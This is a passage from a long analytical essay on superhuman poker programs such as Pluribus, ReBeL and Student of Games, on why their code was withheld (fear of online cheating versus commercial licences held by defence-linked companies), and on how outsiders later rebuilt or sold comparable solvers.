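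Pluribus instead uses the blueprint and the three versions of it that lean toward folding, calling or raising. Each remaining player chooses among these four without seeing what the others choose. To make the folding version, for example, the program multiplies the blueprint's probability of folding by five and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If the blueprint folds 10% of the time, calls 60% and raises 30%, the new weights are 50, 60 and 30, so the folding version folds about 36% of the time, calls 43% and raises 21%.

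For example, a strategy that bluffs too often does badly in the calculation once opponents can switch to the version that calls more. Brown and Sandholm estimate that stopping the search early cut the computing and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

Pluribus also estimates the probability that each player holds each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, and updates these estimates after each betting round. Because its opponents' strategies are unknown, it calculates the probabilities as if they played the way it does. The estimates are wrong if a human plays very differently, and there is no theoretical guarantee against the losses that could follow. To reduce this risk, the program always starts its search at the beginning of the current betting round, which allows for opponents having played the whole round differently.

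### Two experiments with professionals

In the experiment with five humans and one copy of Pluribus, thirteen professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker took turns at the table over 12 days. They played under aliases and earned between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand, depending on their results. Pluribus won 48 mbb/game, a very high rate at a six-player table, but the standard error of 25 makes the evidence weaker than for Libratus.

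Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which checks only whether the program was better than break-even, and found a p-value of 0.028. A conventional two-sided 95% interval would run from about −1 to 97 mbb/game. The analysis leaves out 13 hands that the professionals played beyond the planned number. Including them would have raised the win rate to 51 mbb/game, so Pluribus gained about 33 big blinds in those 13 hands even after an adjustment for luck.

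In the other experiment, one human played against five copies of Pluribus. The copies could not conspire against him, because the program receives no information about who its opponents are. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson played 5,000 hands each and lost an average of 32 mbb/game, with a standard error of 15. Elias lost 40 and Ferguson 25. After Brown and Sandholm finished their paper, Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player in the world at this form of poker, also played 5,000 hands. According to Facebook, he lost 5 mbb/game with a standard error of 10, too little to distinguish from breaking even. Pluribus is very probably better than most professionals, but its advantage over the best is less certain.

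### Why the code was the main barrier

Even a smaller edge would make money online, where most opponents are much weaker. Facebook calculated that at blinds of $50 and $100, Pluribus would have made about $1,000 an hour against the five professionals. At blinds of $1 and $2, the same win rate would earn about $20 an hour before the site's fee, enough to recover the $144 it would cost to compute the blueprint in about seven hours.

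| | Libratus (2017) | Pluribus (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Heads-up no-limit | Six-player no-limit |
| Computing for the blueprint | About 6 million core-hours | 12,400 core-hours |
| Cost at the Pluribus rate | About $70,000 | $144 |
| Hardware during play | 1,400 cores of a supercomputer | 28 cores, under 128 GB of memory |
| Result against professionals | 147 mbb/game | 48 mbb/game against five, 32 with five copies against one |

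Pluribus needed more memory than most home computers have, but anyone could rent a suitable machine. Brown told Business Insider that similar software could probably run on an iPhone and play only slightly worse. Pluribus took 20 seconds per hand when it played copies of itself, about twice as fast as professionals usually play, so it would not have slowed down an online game.

The cost of computing Cepheus's full strategy was an obstacle even for people who had its code. But anyone with the code for Pluribus could have trained a blueprint in eight days for less than the price of a cheap phone. Withholding only the trained strategy would therefore have done almost nothing to keep Pluribus away from cheats, so a group that wanted to do that had to withhold the code.

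Without the code, a cheat would have to do the engineering. Low computing costs help with that too, because a programmer who finds a mistake can repeat the training for another $144. But that estimate covers only one successful run, not the failed attempts or the programmers' time, and Pluribus drew on 16 years of work in Sandholm's laboratory. Withholding the code made copying slower and harder, though programmers later built their own versions from the published description.

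### What they published and what they withheld

Brown and Sandholm published the following:

- the paper in *Science*, which explains the method and reports both experiments
- a supplement with pseudocode, many of the program's exact settings, the hardware it used and each professional's results under an alias
- a zipped data file

They withheld the source code and the trained blueprint.

The pseudocode for training is much more complete than the pseudocode for play. The training pseudocode covers three pages and includes details such as when the program starts to ignore some actions (after 200 minutes) and the regret below which it ignores them (−300,000,000). The pseudocode for play takes nineteen lines, two of which only call a routine named "Search." Brown and Sandholm call the search "the most intricate component of the system" and describe it over several pages of prose, which a reader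 would have to turn into a program. The supplement also lists the blueprint's bet sizes for the last two betting rounds but not for the first two, so a programmer would have to choose those.

A skilled researcher could work with the published material and test its ideas on other games, but a cheat would still lack the part that made the program strong.

### The reasons they gave

Brown and Sandholm explain why they withheld the code in the paper's statement on data and materials. They point out that people play poker for money, and conclude that the risk of releasing the code is greater than the benefits. They included the pseudocode to help others reproduce the work. They don't specify the risk or who would bear it, but they probably mean that people would use the program to cheat.

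Brown was more explicit in interviews. "It could be very dangerous for the poker community," he said in a remark that Smithsonian Magazine quoted from MIT Technology Review. Scientific American reported that releasing the code would probably help superhuman programs spread and could badly disrupt online poker.

Brown, however, told Business Insider that they had decided against a release "in part because of the potential impact on the poker community." The words "in part" imply at least one other reason, and the article does not report any. People often say "in part" out of caution, so the phrase alone is weak evidence, but Brown and Sandholm had themselves disclosed an obvious candidate for another reason.

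### Who owned the code and who could use it

In the competing interests statement, directly before the one on data and materials, Brown and Sandholm disclose that they both have an ownership interest in Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot. These companies had exclusively licensed earlier game-solving code from Sandholm's laboratory, and that code "constitutes the bulk of the code in Pluribus."

The arrangement is clearer in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), which divides the code into two parts:

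| Part of Pluribus | Who could use it | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Code and technology from Sandholm's laboratory | Strategic Machine | Poker, gaming, business and medicine |
| The same | Strategy Robot | Defence and intelligence |
| Poker-specific code that Carnegie Mellon and Facebook wrote for Pluribus | The parties to the project | Anything except defence |

Facebook could therefore use the new code for anything except defence. But Pluribus could not run on that code alone, and the rest was covered by Carnegie Mellon's licensing arrangement. Facebook had no immediate plans for the program, according to Scientific American, and Brown said the researchers were going to "close the books on poker."

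In August 2018, nearly a year before the Pluribus paper, Strategy Robot received a $10 million contract from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that looks for useful commercial technology. The company was to investigate how Sandholm's algorithms could apply to military simulations, according to Mönch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme*.

A further contract, with the Air Force Research Laboratory, followed in December 2020. It was worth up to $2.7 million and ran until August 2022, according to HigherGov's *Computational Game Theory AI Solution with a Clear Air Force Stakeholder Need*. In the summary of its proposal, Strategy Robot cited both *Science* papers as evidence of its expertise and said it had been working on an Air Force planning problem for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff since November 2018. Also in December 2020, *Sandholm Wins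 AAAI Engelmore Award* (Spice, 2020) described Strategy Robot as selling products for defence and intelligence, and Strategic Machine as applying the technology to business, finance and gaming.

The Pentagon is still interested in software of this kind. In May 2026 it invited proposals for a wargaming program that computes approximate Nash equilibria and needs only modest computing power, according to the contract-listing service Sweetspot (2026).

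### Safety or commercial exclusivity

The concern about cheating was reasonable. Pluribus played the most popular form of poker, it was cheap to train and run, and its code would have spared a cheat most of the work. Facebook had no obvious product to protect. The published pseudocode also counts somewhat against a purely commercial motive, because people mainly trying to guard a trade secret would be unlikely to publish so many of their settings. But scientists who publish in *Science* have to give their colleagues some way to check the work, and competitors would still have lacked the finished program.

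The dates support the commercial explanation. Strategic Machine held its exclusive licence by December 2017, a year and a half before Brown and Sandholm published their reason for withholding Pluribus. Unless the licences made an exception for research or the companies agreed, the two researchers probably could not have released most of the code, even if cheating had not been a concern. They also had a financial reason not to ask for an exception, because a release would have given their companies' code to competitors.

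It is less clear how much competitors could have done with the code. In 2017 Sandholm and Brown said the major challenge outside games was turning a real situation into a model with clearly defined actions and payoffs. A poker program does not do that for a military planner. Still, the code would have saved a rival firm years of work on the algorithms, and a company with a $10 million contract had reason to care about that.

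The code for Libratus also stayed private, although cheating was a much smaller worry because running the program as it played in the match took a supercomputer. This suggests that Sandholm's laboratory would have kept the Pluribus code private even without the fear of cheating. But the evidence is weak, since academic groups often don't release code, sometimes only because tidying it up is a lot of work. A cheat might also have adapted the Libratus code to run on less hardware.

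Strategic Machine's field of use includes poker, which raises a different difficulty for the safety explanation. The public could not have the code, but one company could use it commercially in the game that Brown wanted to protect. This could still be consistent with the safety explanation, because the company could sell training software or help poker sites catch bots without harming players. But the players' protection then depended on what Strategic Machine chose to do, as well as on the code staying secret.

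The two motives are compatible, and either would have been enough to keep the code private. Brown and Sandholm may well have sincerely worried about cheating and also have been unable, or unwilling, to release the code for other reasons. The most useful missing evidence is the text of the licences, which neither the university nor the companies are known to have published. Concern about cheating could have decided the matter only if the licences let the laboratory publish its code for research, because otherwise the code would have stayed private whatever the researchers thought about online poker.

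## ReBeL: releasing the method on a different game

Brown had said the researchers were finished with poker, but a year later he and three colleagues at Facebook published a paper on another poker program. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) presents ReBeL as a general method for two-player games with hidden information. The team kept the poker code private, as Brown and Sandholm had done with Pluribus, but released working code that applies the method to a dice game. They also explained what the poker code would have added to the tools a cheat might already have.

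### Treating hidden cards as public odds

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learns by playing itself and looks ahead both in training and in real games. It relies on each position having a fixed value, but the value of a poker position also depends on how often the players bluff. ReBeL addresses this by including more information in its definition of a position.

Brown and colleagues explain the idea with a game in which two players each receive one card from a 52-card deck and may fold, call or raise. They then imagine a version in which only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, the player announces the probability of folding, calling and raising with each possible card, which takes 156 numbers. The referee checks the player's card and picks an action using those probabilities. Both players then update the odds that the player holds each card. For example, if a player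 announces that they will always raise with an ace and raise 10% of the time with any other card, and the referee raises, the chance that they have an ace goes up from 8% to 45%.

The best strategies in this version are the same as in the ordinary game, but neither player knows anything that the other doesn't. A position in this version, called a public belief state, consists of everything both players can see, plus the probability that each player holds each possible private hand. In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a single value, so a program can learn those values much as AlphaZero does. Hold'em has 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, so ReBeL's network takes in 1,326 probabilities for each player, or 2,652 in total.

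DeepStack's networks learned from randomly generated situations, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go by placing stones at random. ReBeL instead generates its own examples by self-play:

1. From the current position, it builds a model of the game up to the end of the betting round.
2. It runs CFR on the model. Where the model stops before the end of the hand, the value network estimates the rest.
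3. It saves the values that CFR found for the starting position as a training example for the network.
4. It picks one round of the CFR calculation at random, follows that round's strategies to the end of the model, and repeats the process from there. One player acts at random a quarter of the time, so that the network also sees unusual positions.

The network's first estimates are useless. But the last betting round ends in actual wins and losses, so the network can learn the values for that round first and then use them to learn the values for earlier rounds.

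### Search against a real opponent

Human opponents don't announce their strategies, so ReBeL has to assume one for them. This can go wrong, as Brown and colleagues show with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. At equilibrium, players choose rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. A program might calculate that its opponent plays rock 40.01% of the time and paper 39.99%. Paper then looks very slightly profitable, so the program may play it every time, and an opponent who knows this will always choose scissors.

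ReBeL avoids the problem by picking a random round of its CFR calculation and assuming that both players follow that round's strategies. A single round's strategy may be lopsided, but the opponent doesn't know which round ReBeL picked, and the average over all rounds is close to an equilibrium. Brown and colleagues proved that this works if the network is accurate enough.

The proof doesn't fully cover the poker program, which used a faster variant of CFR that the researchers had not shown to be sound. They also trained a version with a proven variant, which lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 ± 3 mbb/game, while the version with the unproven variant won by 9 ± 4 mbb/game.

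### The match against Dong Kim

Dong Kim, who lost the least of the four specialists Libratus beat, played 7,500 hands against ReBeL from home, up to four at a time. He was paid between $0.75 and $2 a hand, depending on his results. After an adjustment for luck, ReBeL won 165 mbb/game. Brown and colleagues give the uncertainty as 69, which they call a standard deviation in one place and a standard error in another. It must be the standard error, because the results of single hands vary far more than that.

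The 95% interval for ReBeL's win rate against Kim runs from about 30 to 300 mbb/game, so ReBeL was very probably better than him. It is less clear whether ReBeL was better than Libratus, which beat Kim by 29 ± 78. The difference of 136 between the two programs' win rates has a standard error of about 104, so it could easily be luck. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), the ReBeL paper, appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its referees' reports. Two of the paper's four referees questioned whether a match against one person was enough to call the program superhuman.

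ReBeL played a hand in less than two seconds on average and never took more than five seconds for a decision. Training it took far more hardware than playing. Ninety machines with eight graphics processors each generated the training examples, and another machine trained the networks. Brown and colleagues don't say how long the machines ran, so its training cost can't be compared with the $144 for Pluribus.

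Going by the layer sizes in the paper, the finished value network contains about 18 million numbers and would take up less than 100 megabytes, so a trained copy would have been very easy to share. Someone with only the code would still have needed a lot of computing to match it, which was not the case with Pluribus.

### The argument in the impact statement

In a section titled "Broader Impact," Brown and colleagues call cheating in games such as poker the most immediate risk of their work. They reason as follows:

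- Superhuman poker programs already exist.
- Those programs generally assume that players have a certain number of chips or use certain bet sizes.
- Retraining them for other amounts takes too much computing to do during a hand.
- ReBeL can work out a strategy for any number of chips and any bet size within seconds.

This is an argument about marginal risk, although they don't use the term:

$$\text{marginal risk} = \text{expected harm with the release} - \text{expected harm without it}.$$

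If ReBeL could do only what cheats' existing software already did, the two terms would be nearly equal, no matter how much money cheats were winning. Brown and colleagues therefore had to identify something new that ReBeL could do.

The number of chips can change the right decision. Suppose a cheat is playing heads-up with blinds of $1 and $2, and his opponent started the hand with $120. After four shared cards, each player has put in $60, and the opponent bets his last $60. The cheat has two hearts and there are two more on the table, so 9 of the 46 cards he can't see would give him a flush. Assume that he wins if a heart comes and loses otherwise. Calling earns him, on average,

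$$\frac{9}{46}\times 180 - \frac{37}{46}\times 60 \approx -13 \text{ dollars},$$

so he should fold.

Now suppose both players started with $400, or 200 big blinds, as is usual in research matches. If the cheat calls the same $60 bet, each player has $280 left to bet. He should call if he can win at least $67 more on average when a heart comes, without losing more when it doesn't. A program built only for $400 stacks might therefore recommend calling in the $120 game, where each such call would cost him $13. ReBeL's network takes the size of the pot relative to the players' chips as an input, so it can distinguish the two situations.

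### How strong the argument is

The argument is stronger for stack sizes than for bet sizes. DeepStack already computed a new strategy for the exact bet it faced, and so did Libratus in the later rounds. Even for stack sizes, a cheat wouldn't have to retrain during a hand. Only the smaller stack matters in a heads-up game, so he could prepare strategies for several sizes in advance and use the closest one. Ten blueprints at Pluribus's cost of $144 each would come to $1,440. ReBeL would be more accurate and convenient, but the older methods could have handled many of the same situations.

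The evidence for ReBeL's advantage is also incomplete. Brown and colleagues trained it with stacks of 50 to 250 big blinds but always tested it at 200. It probably plays well at other depths in that range, but they published no results for them, and they did not train it on shorter stacks. ReBeL plays only heads-up, while most no-limit games online have six seats.

On the other hand, the comparison with existing superhuman programs understates the added risk. Cheats couldn't download Libratus or Pluribus, and the marginal risk depends on what software they could get. They could get Slumbot, whose author had published the code for its no-limit version, and ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45 ± 5 mbb/game. They could also buy solvers, which the impact statement doesn't mention.

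The decision to withhold the code seems reasonable, though more because no program of this strength was publicly available than because ReBeL could handle unusual stacks. The paper includes pseudocode and many of the training settings, which gave cheats some help, so withholding the code could prevent only the additional harm the code would have done.

Brown and colleagues write that they withheld the poker code "partly for this reason." The other reasons they give are that the Liar's Dice code is easier to understand and that researchers can more easily change the size of the game. These are good reasons to release the Liar's Dice code, but they don't explain why Facebook couldn't release both. Like Brown's "in part" about Pluribus, "partly" may or may not imply a further reason.

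GamesBeat left out the qualification and reported that the team had withheld the code for fear of enabling cheating. Facebook's own announcement, Meta AI's *ReBeL* (2020), presents the Liar's Dice release as a way to help other researchers and doesn't mention cheating.

### What the Liar's Dice code can show

In the two-player version of Liar's Dice that Facebook used, each player secretly rolls one or more dice. The players then take turns bidding on how many of their combined dice show a certain face. Each bid must name more dice than the last, or the same number with a higher face. When a player challenges a bid, both reveal their dice, and the bidder wins if at least that many dice match the face he named. Dice showing the highest face count as any face.

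Facebook released the full program for this game under the Apache licence, which permits commercial use, together with trained networks for four small versions. The largest of the one-die versions uses six-sided dice. There are 12 possible bids, and because bids must keep rising, any set of them can occur in only one order. Counting the six possible rolls of the player whose turn it is, the number of decision points is

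$$2^{12} \times 6 = 24{,}576.$$

In a game this small, unlike in full no-limit hold'em, researchers can calculate the program's exploitability and see whether training lowers it. Across the four versions, Brown and colleagues reported exploitability of at most 0.024 per game when ReBeL searched with CFR, and at most 0.041 when it used fictitious play, an older method. Ordinary CFR, run on the whole game, did better, at about 0.002 or less, but becomes impractical as games grow.

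The code therefore provides a good test of the general method, but other researchers could not use it to repeat the match with Kim or the wins over other programs, or to check how fast ReBeL plays hold'em. The released version also differs from the poker version in ways that probably affected how well ReBeL plays poker.

| | Hold'em (withheld) | Liar's Dice (released) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible private holdings per player | 1,326 | 4 to 9 |
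| Value network | 6 layers of 1,536 units | 2 layers of 256 units |
| Second network to suggest a starting strategy | Yes | No |
| Search in the main results | A faster, unproven variant of CFR | A proven variant of CFR, or fictitious play |
| Examples processed in training | About 4.5 billion | About 26 million |
| Hardware generating examples | 720 graphics processors | 60 processor threads |

The search method matters most for checking the poker results, because ReBeL lost to Baby Tartanian8 with one variant and beat it with another. The published Liar's Dice results don't cover the variant that won.

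### From Liar's Dice to a poker program

The release is small. Sokrates' *Components & Dependencies* (2022), an automated analysis of the code, counts 4,647 lines in 36 files, with about half of the lines in the main Liar's Dice folder. A programmer adapting the code to hold'em could reuse the training loop and some of the search, but would have to write the rules, write a fast way to compare hands, and choose bet sizes. They would also have to add the second network, the faster CFR variant, and code to deal new cards between betting rounds, since players roll only once in a game of Liar's Dice.

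The paper describes all these additions, so a skilled programmer could probably write a working version within months. The training would be harder to repeat, but a cheat doesn't need to beat Dong Kim, and a much smaller training run might produce a program good enough to beat ordinary players.

The DeepStack team had also released code for a small game, but that game was a form of poker. Liar's Dice is less like the games on poker sites. Facebook also had a scientific reason to choose it, which was to show that ReBeL could play more than poker. The team had therefore already written the code for its experiments, and releasing it was an easy way to let others study the method.

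### The conference's new rule

Brown and colleagues had to include a statement of their work's potential broader impact, which NeurIPS required of every paper for the first time in 2020. In its *Call For Papers* (2020), NeurIPS told researchers to discuss both positive and negative outcomes and warned that it could reject a paper on ethical grounds. It strongly encouraged them to submit code but did not require it.

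The rule probably explains why the reasoning about ReBeL is so much more detailed than the single sentence about risk in the Pluribus paper. The added detail is therefore weak evidence that the researchers had become more worried about cheating. But the rule didn't tell them what to write, and they could have satisfied it with a much vaguer statement.

NeurIPS required a second group with expertise in ethics to approve any paper that referees flagged for ethical concerns, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts*. None of ReBeL's four referees mentioned cheating in their published reports. One answered "No" when asked whether others could reproduce the work, and wanted open code for a standard small game.

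### DeepMind's Student of Games

In December 2021, DeepMind published a similar program called Player of Games, later renamed Student of Games. Several of its creators, including Schmid, Moravčík, Burch and Bowling, had worked on DeepStack. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) describes one algorithm that plays chess, Go, heads-up no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a hidden player. Like ReBeL, the algorithm learns from self-play and uses CFR to search, but it extends its model of the game step by step toward the most relevant positions.

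Schmid and colleagues' program beat Slumbot at poker by 7 ± 3 mbb/game. They also list ReBeL's win over Slumbot, 45 ± 5, which they took from Facebook's paper. The comparison suggests that ReBeL was stronger, but a program that wins more from a weaker opponent doesn't always win head to head. Facebook made this harder for other researchers to test by keeping the poker code private. Schmid and colleagues would have needed its help to play the two programs against each other. They could play Slumbot because its author shared his code and helped them run it.

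Schmid and colleagues published pseudocode, the network designs and the training settings. In their statement on data and materials, they write that the paper and its supplement contain all the data needed to evaluate their conclusions. They offer no code or trained networks, give no reason for this, and don't discuss cheating.

By Facebook's reasoning, releasing Student of Games' poker program would have added less risk than releasing ReBeL, because Student of Games played only with stacks of 200 big blinds. DeepMind didn't release the chess code either, although players could already download Stockfish, a free chess program that outperformed Student of Games at its strongest setting in the team's own tests. Fear of cheating at poker therefore probably doesn't fully explain the decision. DeepMind may simply have kept its research code private as a general practice.

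## How others rebuilt or sold what was withheld

Of the major programs from 2015 to 2021, only Cepheus came with code that could play hold'em. Outsiders who wanted a strong no-limit program had to write one from the published descriptions, adapt somebody else's code or buy a product. Many did, and GitHub now has plenty of poker programs. But few of their makers tested them against a strong opponent, so a program's release date often doesn't show when strong play became available.

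### From pseudocode to a working program

Sandholm and Brown warned in 2017 that the optimizations behind Libratus's speed "take a while to understand and implement correctly." They wrote its most important parts in C++ and used about 4,700 processor cores. A programmer with a single computer would have needed those optimizations even more.

Pluribus mostly removed hardware as an obstacle to rebuilding a superhuman poker AI. *Let's Read*, a blog post about the Pluribus paper from July 2019, estimates that the main parts for a machine that could run Pluribus cost less than $2,000. In the comments, a reader asked whether anyone with the pseudocode now only had to recode the program, or whether something crucial was missing.

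Later attempts suggest that programmers lacked some of the details and also an easy way to find their own mistakes. A poker program with a serious bug still wins many hands, because luck decides so much. In one long heads-up no-limit match from 2020, described below, the results of single hands had a standard deviation of about 17 big blinds. With that much variation, the number of hands needed to detect an edge of 50 mbb/game with 95% confidence is about

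$$\left(\frac{1.96 \times 17}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 444{,}000.$$

A programmer working alone also needs a good opponent to play all those hands against, and for most of this period that was a program called Slumbot.

### Bots that anyone could download

People published complete poker programs well before Cepheus. Ian Fellows released programs with their source code in 2008. Students at the Technical University of Darmstadt wrote a dozen more for courses in 2008 and 2009, and their department offers all of them for free on *Computer Poker Bots*. They run on competition software from the Alberta group.

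The best of the Darmstadt bots, AKI-RealBot, simulated how a hand might continue, using records of how often each opponent had folded, called or raised. It came second in the six-player limit event of the 2008 Annual Computer Poker Competition, and another Darmstadt bot came third in a three-player event the next year. Both bots were playing other programs, so the results don't show how they would have done against strong humans. The department calls some of the bots "somewhat premature" and thinks longer training would have helped.

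The Alberta group also gave away a more powerful tool. Gibson's *Open Pure CFR* provides C++ code for computing and playing strategies with a version of CFR that saves time and memory. The group had used the same algorithm for its entry in the 2013 competition.

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes Slumbot as the best open-source poker bot before 2025. Eric Jackson's no-limit version won the competition in 2018, the last time it was held. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jackson opened an interface in 2021 that let other people's programs play against Slumbot automatically.

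Slumbot plays from a stored blueprint and does not search, so opponents can exploit it with unusual bet sizes. Jackson is not known to have tested it against top professionals, so there is no direct evidence that it is superhuman. But a cheat who wanted a champion-level heads-up program could have started from Slumbot's code instead of the *Science* papers.

### Rebuilding DeepStack

The DeepStack team released code only for Leduc hold'em, a game played with a six-card deck. *DeepHoldem* extends that code to full heads-up no-limit hold'em. Its developer was testing it by about June 2018, little more than a year after the DeepStack paper.

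The author had to replace or simplify several parts. The program's networks are smaller than DeepStack's, and the author trained each on a million situations, whereas the DeepStack team used ten million for the network that handles four shared cards. The program is also slower, taking about 12 seconds on a data-centre graphics card to act after the first three shared cards appear, while DeepStack averaged under five seconds on a consumer card.

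*DeepHoldem* beat Slumbot by a large margin, 420 mbb/game, but over only 2,616 hands. If results varied as much from hand to hand as in the 2020 match, the standard error was about 330 mbb/game. The author reckons that the match was as informative as an ordinary one with twice as many hands, which would lower the standard error to about 240, but the win could still easily be luck. The download also lacks most of the trained networks, so anyone who wants the program to play a whole hand has to generate the data and train them.

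These networks are easy to get wrong, and *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2018), an independent study of the method, warns that wrong predictions could make the resulting strategy highly exploitable. *DeepHoldem* groups similar hands before passing them to its network, as DeepStack did with 1,000 groups.

Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) made a much more careful attempt in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*. Three of them worked at a company called Minimal AI, and the fourth was Noam Brown, so they had unusual expertise. They followed the DeepStack paper closely but found that its team had never published how it grouped hands in the last betting round. They worked around this with a neural network of their own.

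To check their copy, they compared how often it folded each hand on its first action with how often DeepStack did in the match logs the Alberta team had released. The frequencies were similar. *DeepHoldem*'s developer had used the logs in the same way. Match logs are too small a sample to reveal a whole strategy, but a programmer can use them to detect a badly wrong opening strategy.

The copy then lost to Slumbot, a free program, by 63 ± 40 mbb/game over 150,000 hands. The 40 is one standard error, so the two programs may have been about equal. Still, a faithful copy of a program that had beaten professionals by 492 mbb/game failed to beat Slumbot. This supports a complaint by Sandholm and Brown, who pointed out in 2017 that the DeepStack team had published no wins over earlier programs and had refused a match against Baby Tartanian8. It also suggests that the withheld code was less valuable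 than DeepStack's result against humans implied.

Zarick and colleagues went on to build a stronger program, Supremus, with the same type of network. They made four main changes:

- They trained on far more examples, including 50 million situations from the last betting round, 20 million from the one before and 5 million from the one before that.
- They used a version of CFR that gets close to an equilibrium in fewer rounds.
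- They ran the whole calculation on a graphics processor, which completed 1,000 rounds of CFR in 0.8 seconds, more than six times as fast as DeepStack.
- They let the program consider more bet sizes.

Supremus beat Slumbot by 176 ± 44 mbb/game, also over 150,000 hands. The difference of 239 mbb/game between the copy and Supremus is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. It is perhaps the best measurement of the gap between a published method and a strong program, since both programs use the same idea.

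Zarick and colleagues offer neither code nor trained networks, but their paper gives the bet sizes, the size of the networks and the amount of training data, which would save another programmer a lot of experimenting.

### Copies of Pluribus

Several programmers have tried to rebuild Pluribus, with much weaker results. *Poker MCCFRM* roughly follows the *Science* paper. Its author discontinued the first version, which nobody had tested with more than two players, and listed training with a variable number of players as an open task for the second. The project has therefore not yet reached poker with more than two players, the problem that made Pluribus new.

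ivng8, in *PokerAI*, combines a blueprint with depth-limited search, the part of Pluribus that Brown and Sandholm described mostly in prose. *robopoker* is a no-limit solver in the programming language Rust, with separate packages for grouping hands, running CFR and storing the results. It looks more like a finished piece of software. None of these authors is known to have published results against professionals or a strong program, so their code shows that people can reproduce the structure of Pluribus, but not its strength.

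DeepMind's OpenSpiel, a free library of games and learning algorithms released in 2019, also gives programmers many of the parts of a poker AI, including CFR+ and related algorithms that they can use or compare with their own. But it is a research toolkit and does not come with a strong hold'em strategy. DeepMind's researchers shared these general tools for years while keeping the code for Student of Games private.

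### Solvers for sale

Commercial solvers went on sale around 2015, before Libratus or Pluribus had played anyone. The user enters the shared cards, the pot size, each player's remaining chips and possible hands, and the bet sizes to consider.

A solver's answer depends on what the user enters. A commenter on *Let's Read* explained that professionals had to guess which hands their opponents would hold and could include only two or three bet sizes before the calculation became too large. Pluribus worked out the likely hands itself from the start of every deal. A solver of that time was therefore only a partial substitute for Pluribus, because it was excellent at analyzing a single situation but could not play a whole hand on its own.

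Some of the research reached these products directly. Oskari Tammelin, who invented CFR+ and helped solve limit hold'em with it, wrote *Jesolver*, a calculating engine. Players can use it in place of the one in PioSOLVER, a leading commercial solver. Tammelin says Jesolver is faster and uses less memory because it compresses its data, and that it uses the newest version of the techniques behind Cepheus.

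Other ideas took longer to reach commercial software. In 2020, Zarick and colleagues noted that even the leading programs, including PioSOLVER, did not yet use a network like DeepStack's. By 2022, GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training tools, had a program that combined CFR with deep learning. The program, GTO Wizard AI, played 150,000 hands against Slumbot that year and won 194 ± 41 mbb/game.

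Provost and colleagues, who work at the company, explain that GTO Wizard AI computes its strategy during play and can handle any number of chips and any bet size. Facebook had named this ability as the new risk in ReBeL. GTO Wizard AI also plays at tables with more than two players, but Provost and colleagues give no results for that.

Slumbot is the one opponent that nearly all these programs have in common:

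| Program | Result against Slumbot (mbb/game) | What the public could get |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepHoldem* (2018) | +420, over only 2,616 hands | Code, without most of the trained networks |
| Copy of DeepStack (2020) | −63 ± 40 | Description |
| Supremus (2020) | +176 ± 44 | Description |
| ReBeL (2020) | +45 ± 5 | Description, code for Liar's Dice |
| Student of Games (2021) | +7 ± 3 | Description |
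| GTO Wizard AI (2022) | +194 ± 41 | A commercial product, later free test matches |

The table isn't a reliable ranking of the programs. They may not all have faced the same version of Slumbot, and a program that bets unusual amounts can win a lot from Slumbot without being better against humans. GTO Wizard AI has no published match against professionals, but it is probably superhuman at heads-up play. It beat Slumbot by much more than ReBeL did, and ReBeL then beat Dong Kim, one of the world's best heads-up players.

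In March 2026 the company opened an interface that lets researchers' programs play against GTO Wizard AI. The interface adjusts the results for luck, so measuring a program's strength takes about a tenth as many hands. By the earlier calculation, detecting an edge of 50 mbb/game would take around 44,000 hands instead of 444,000. This gives anyone rebuilding a withheld program a better way to find mistakes than the original researchers had.

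### Free solvers

A programmer who goes by b-inary wrote a solver in Rust that players can download for free. It covers play after the first three shared cards are dealt and has browser and desktop versions. The project page for the desktop version, *desktop-postflop*, dates from June 2022.

Sixteen months later, b-inary stopped work on the project. In *Announcement*, b-inary explained that the project depended too heavily on one person's motivation and that b-inary had begun developing a solver as a business. One user replied that he would happily pay for it if it could export complete strategies. He wrote that the free solver TexasSolver could already do this but was slow.

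The code stayed public under an AGPL licence, which lets anyone use, change and share it if they publish the source of any version they distribute or run as an online service. Sandholm's companies licensed the Pluribus code before anyone outside had it, so they could keep competitors from using it. But by the time b-inary wanted to sell a solver, the free one was already available to everyone, including competitors, and they could keep improving it.

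Other free solvers are mainly for learning. Libert, a student at the University of Liège, wrote one that solves simplified versions of several poker games on a home computer. *TurboFire*, by nickingravallo, describes a bare-bones solver that needs about 500 gigabytes of memory to consider every possible hand, because it does nothing to save space. He recommends reading its code, but warns that anyone who wants to use it in practice would have to reduce its memory use.

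The right test of a solver is how close its answer comes to an equilibrium in the situation the user entered, not a match result. The solver can calculate that itself. A good free solver can therefore be better than any human at the problem it is given, even though it could not play a match.

### Solvers written by AI

In *You're Holding It Wrong*, TurboFire's developer, nickingravallo (2026), describes how he also tried coding agents while working on his solver. These are AI systems that write and run software largely by themselves. He asked Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 to write a solver as good as the popular open-source ones, but every version had a basic flaw that the agents could not fix. One let players bet more chips than they had, and another let a player check when facing a bet. He gave up on the agents in February 2026 and went back to working out the code piece by piece,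 asking a language model only single questions.

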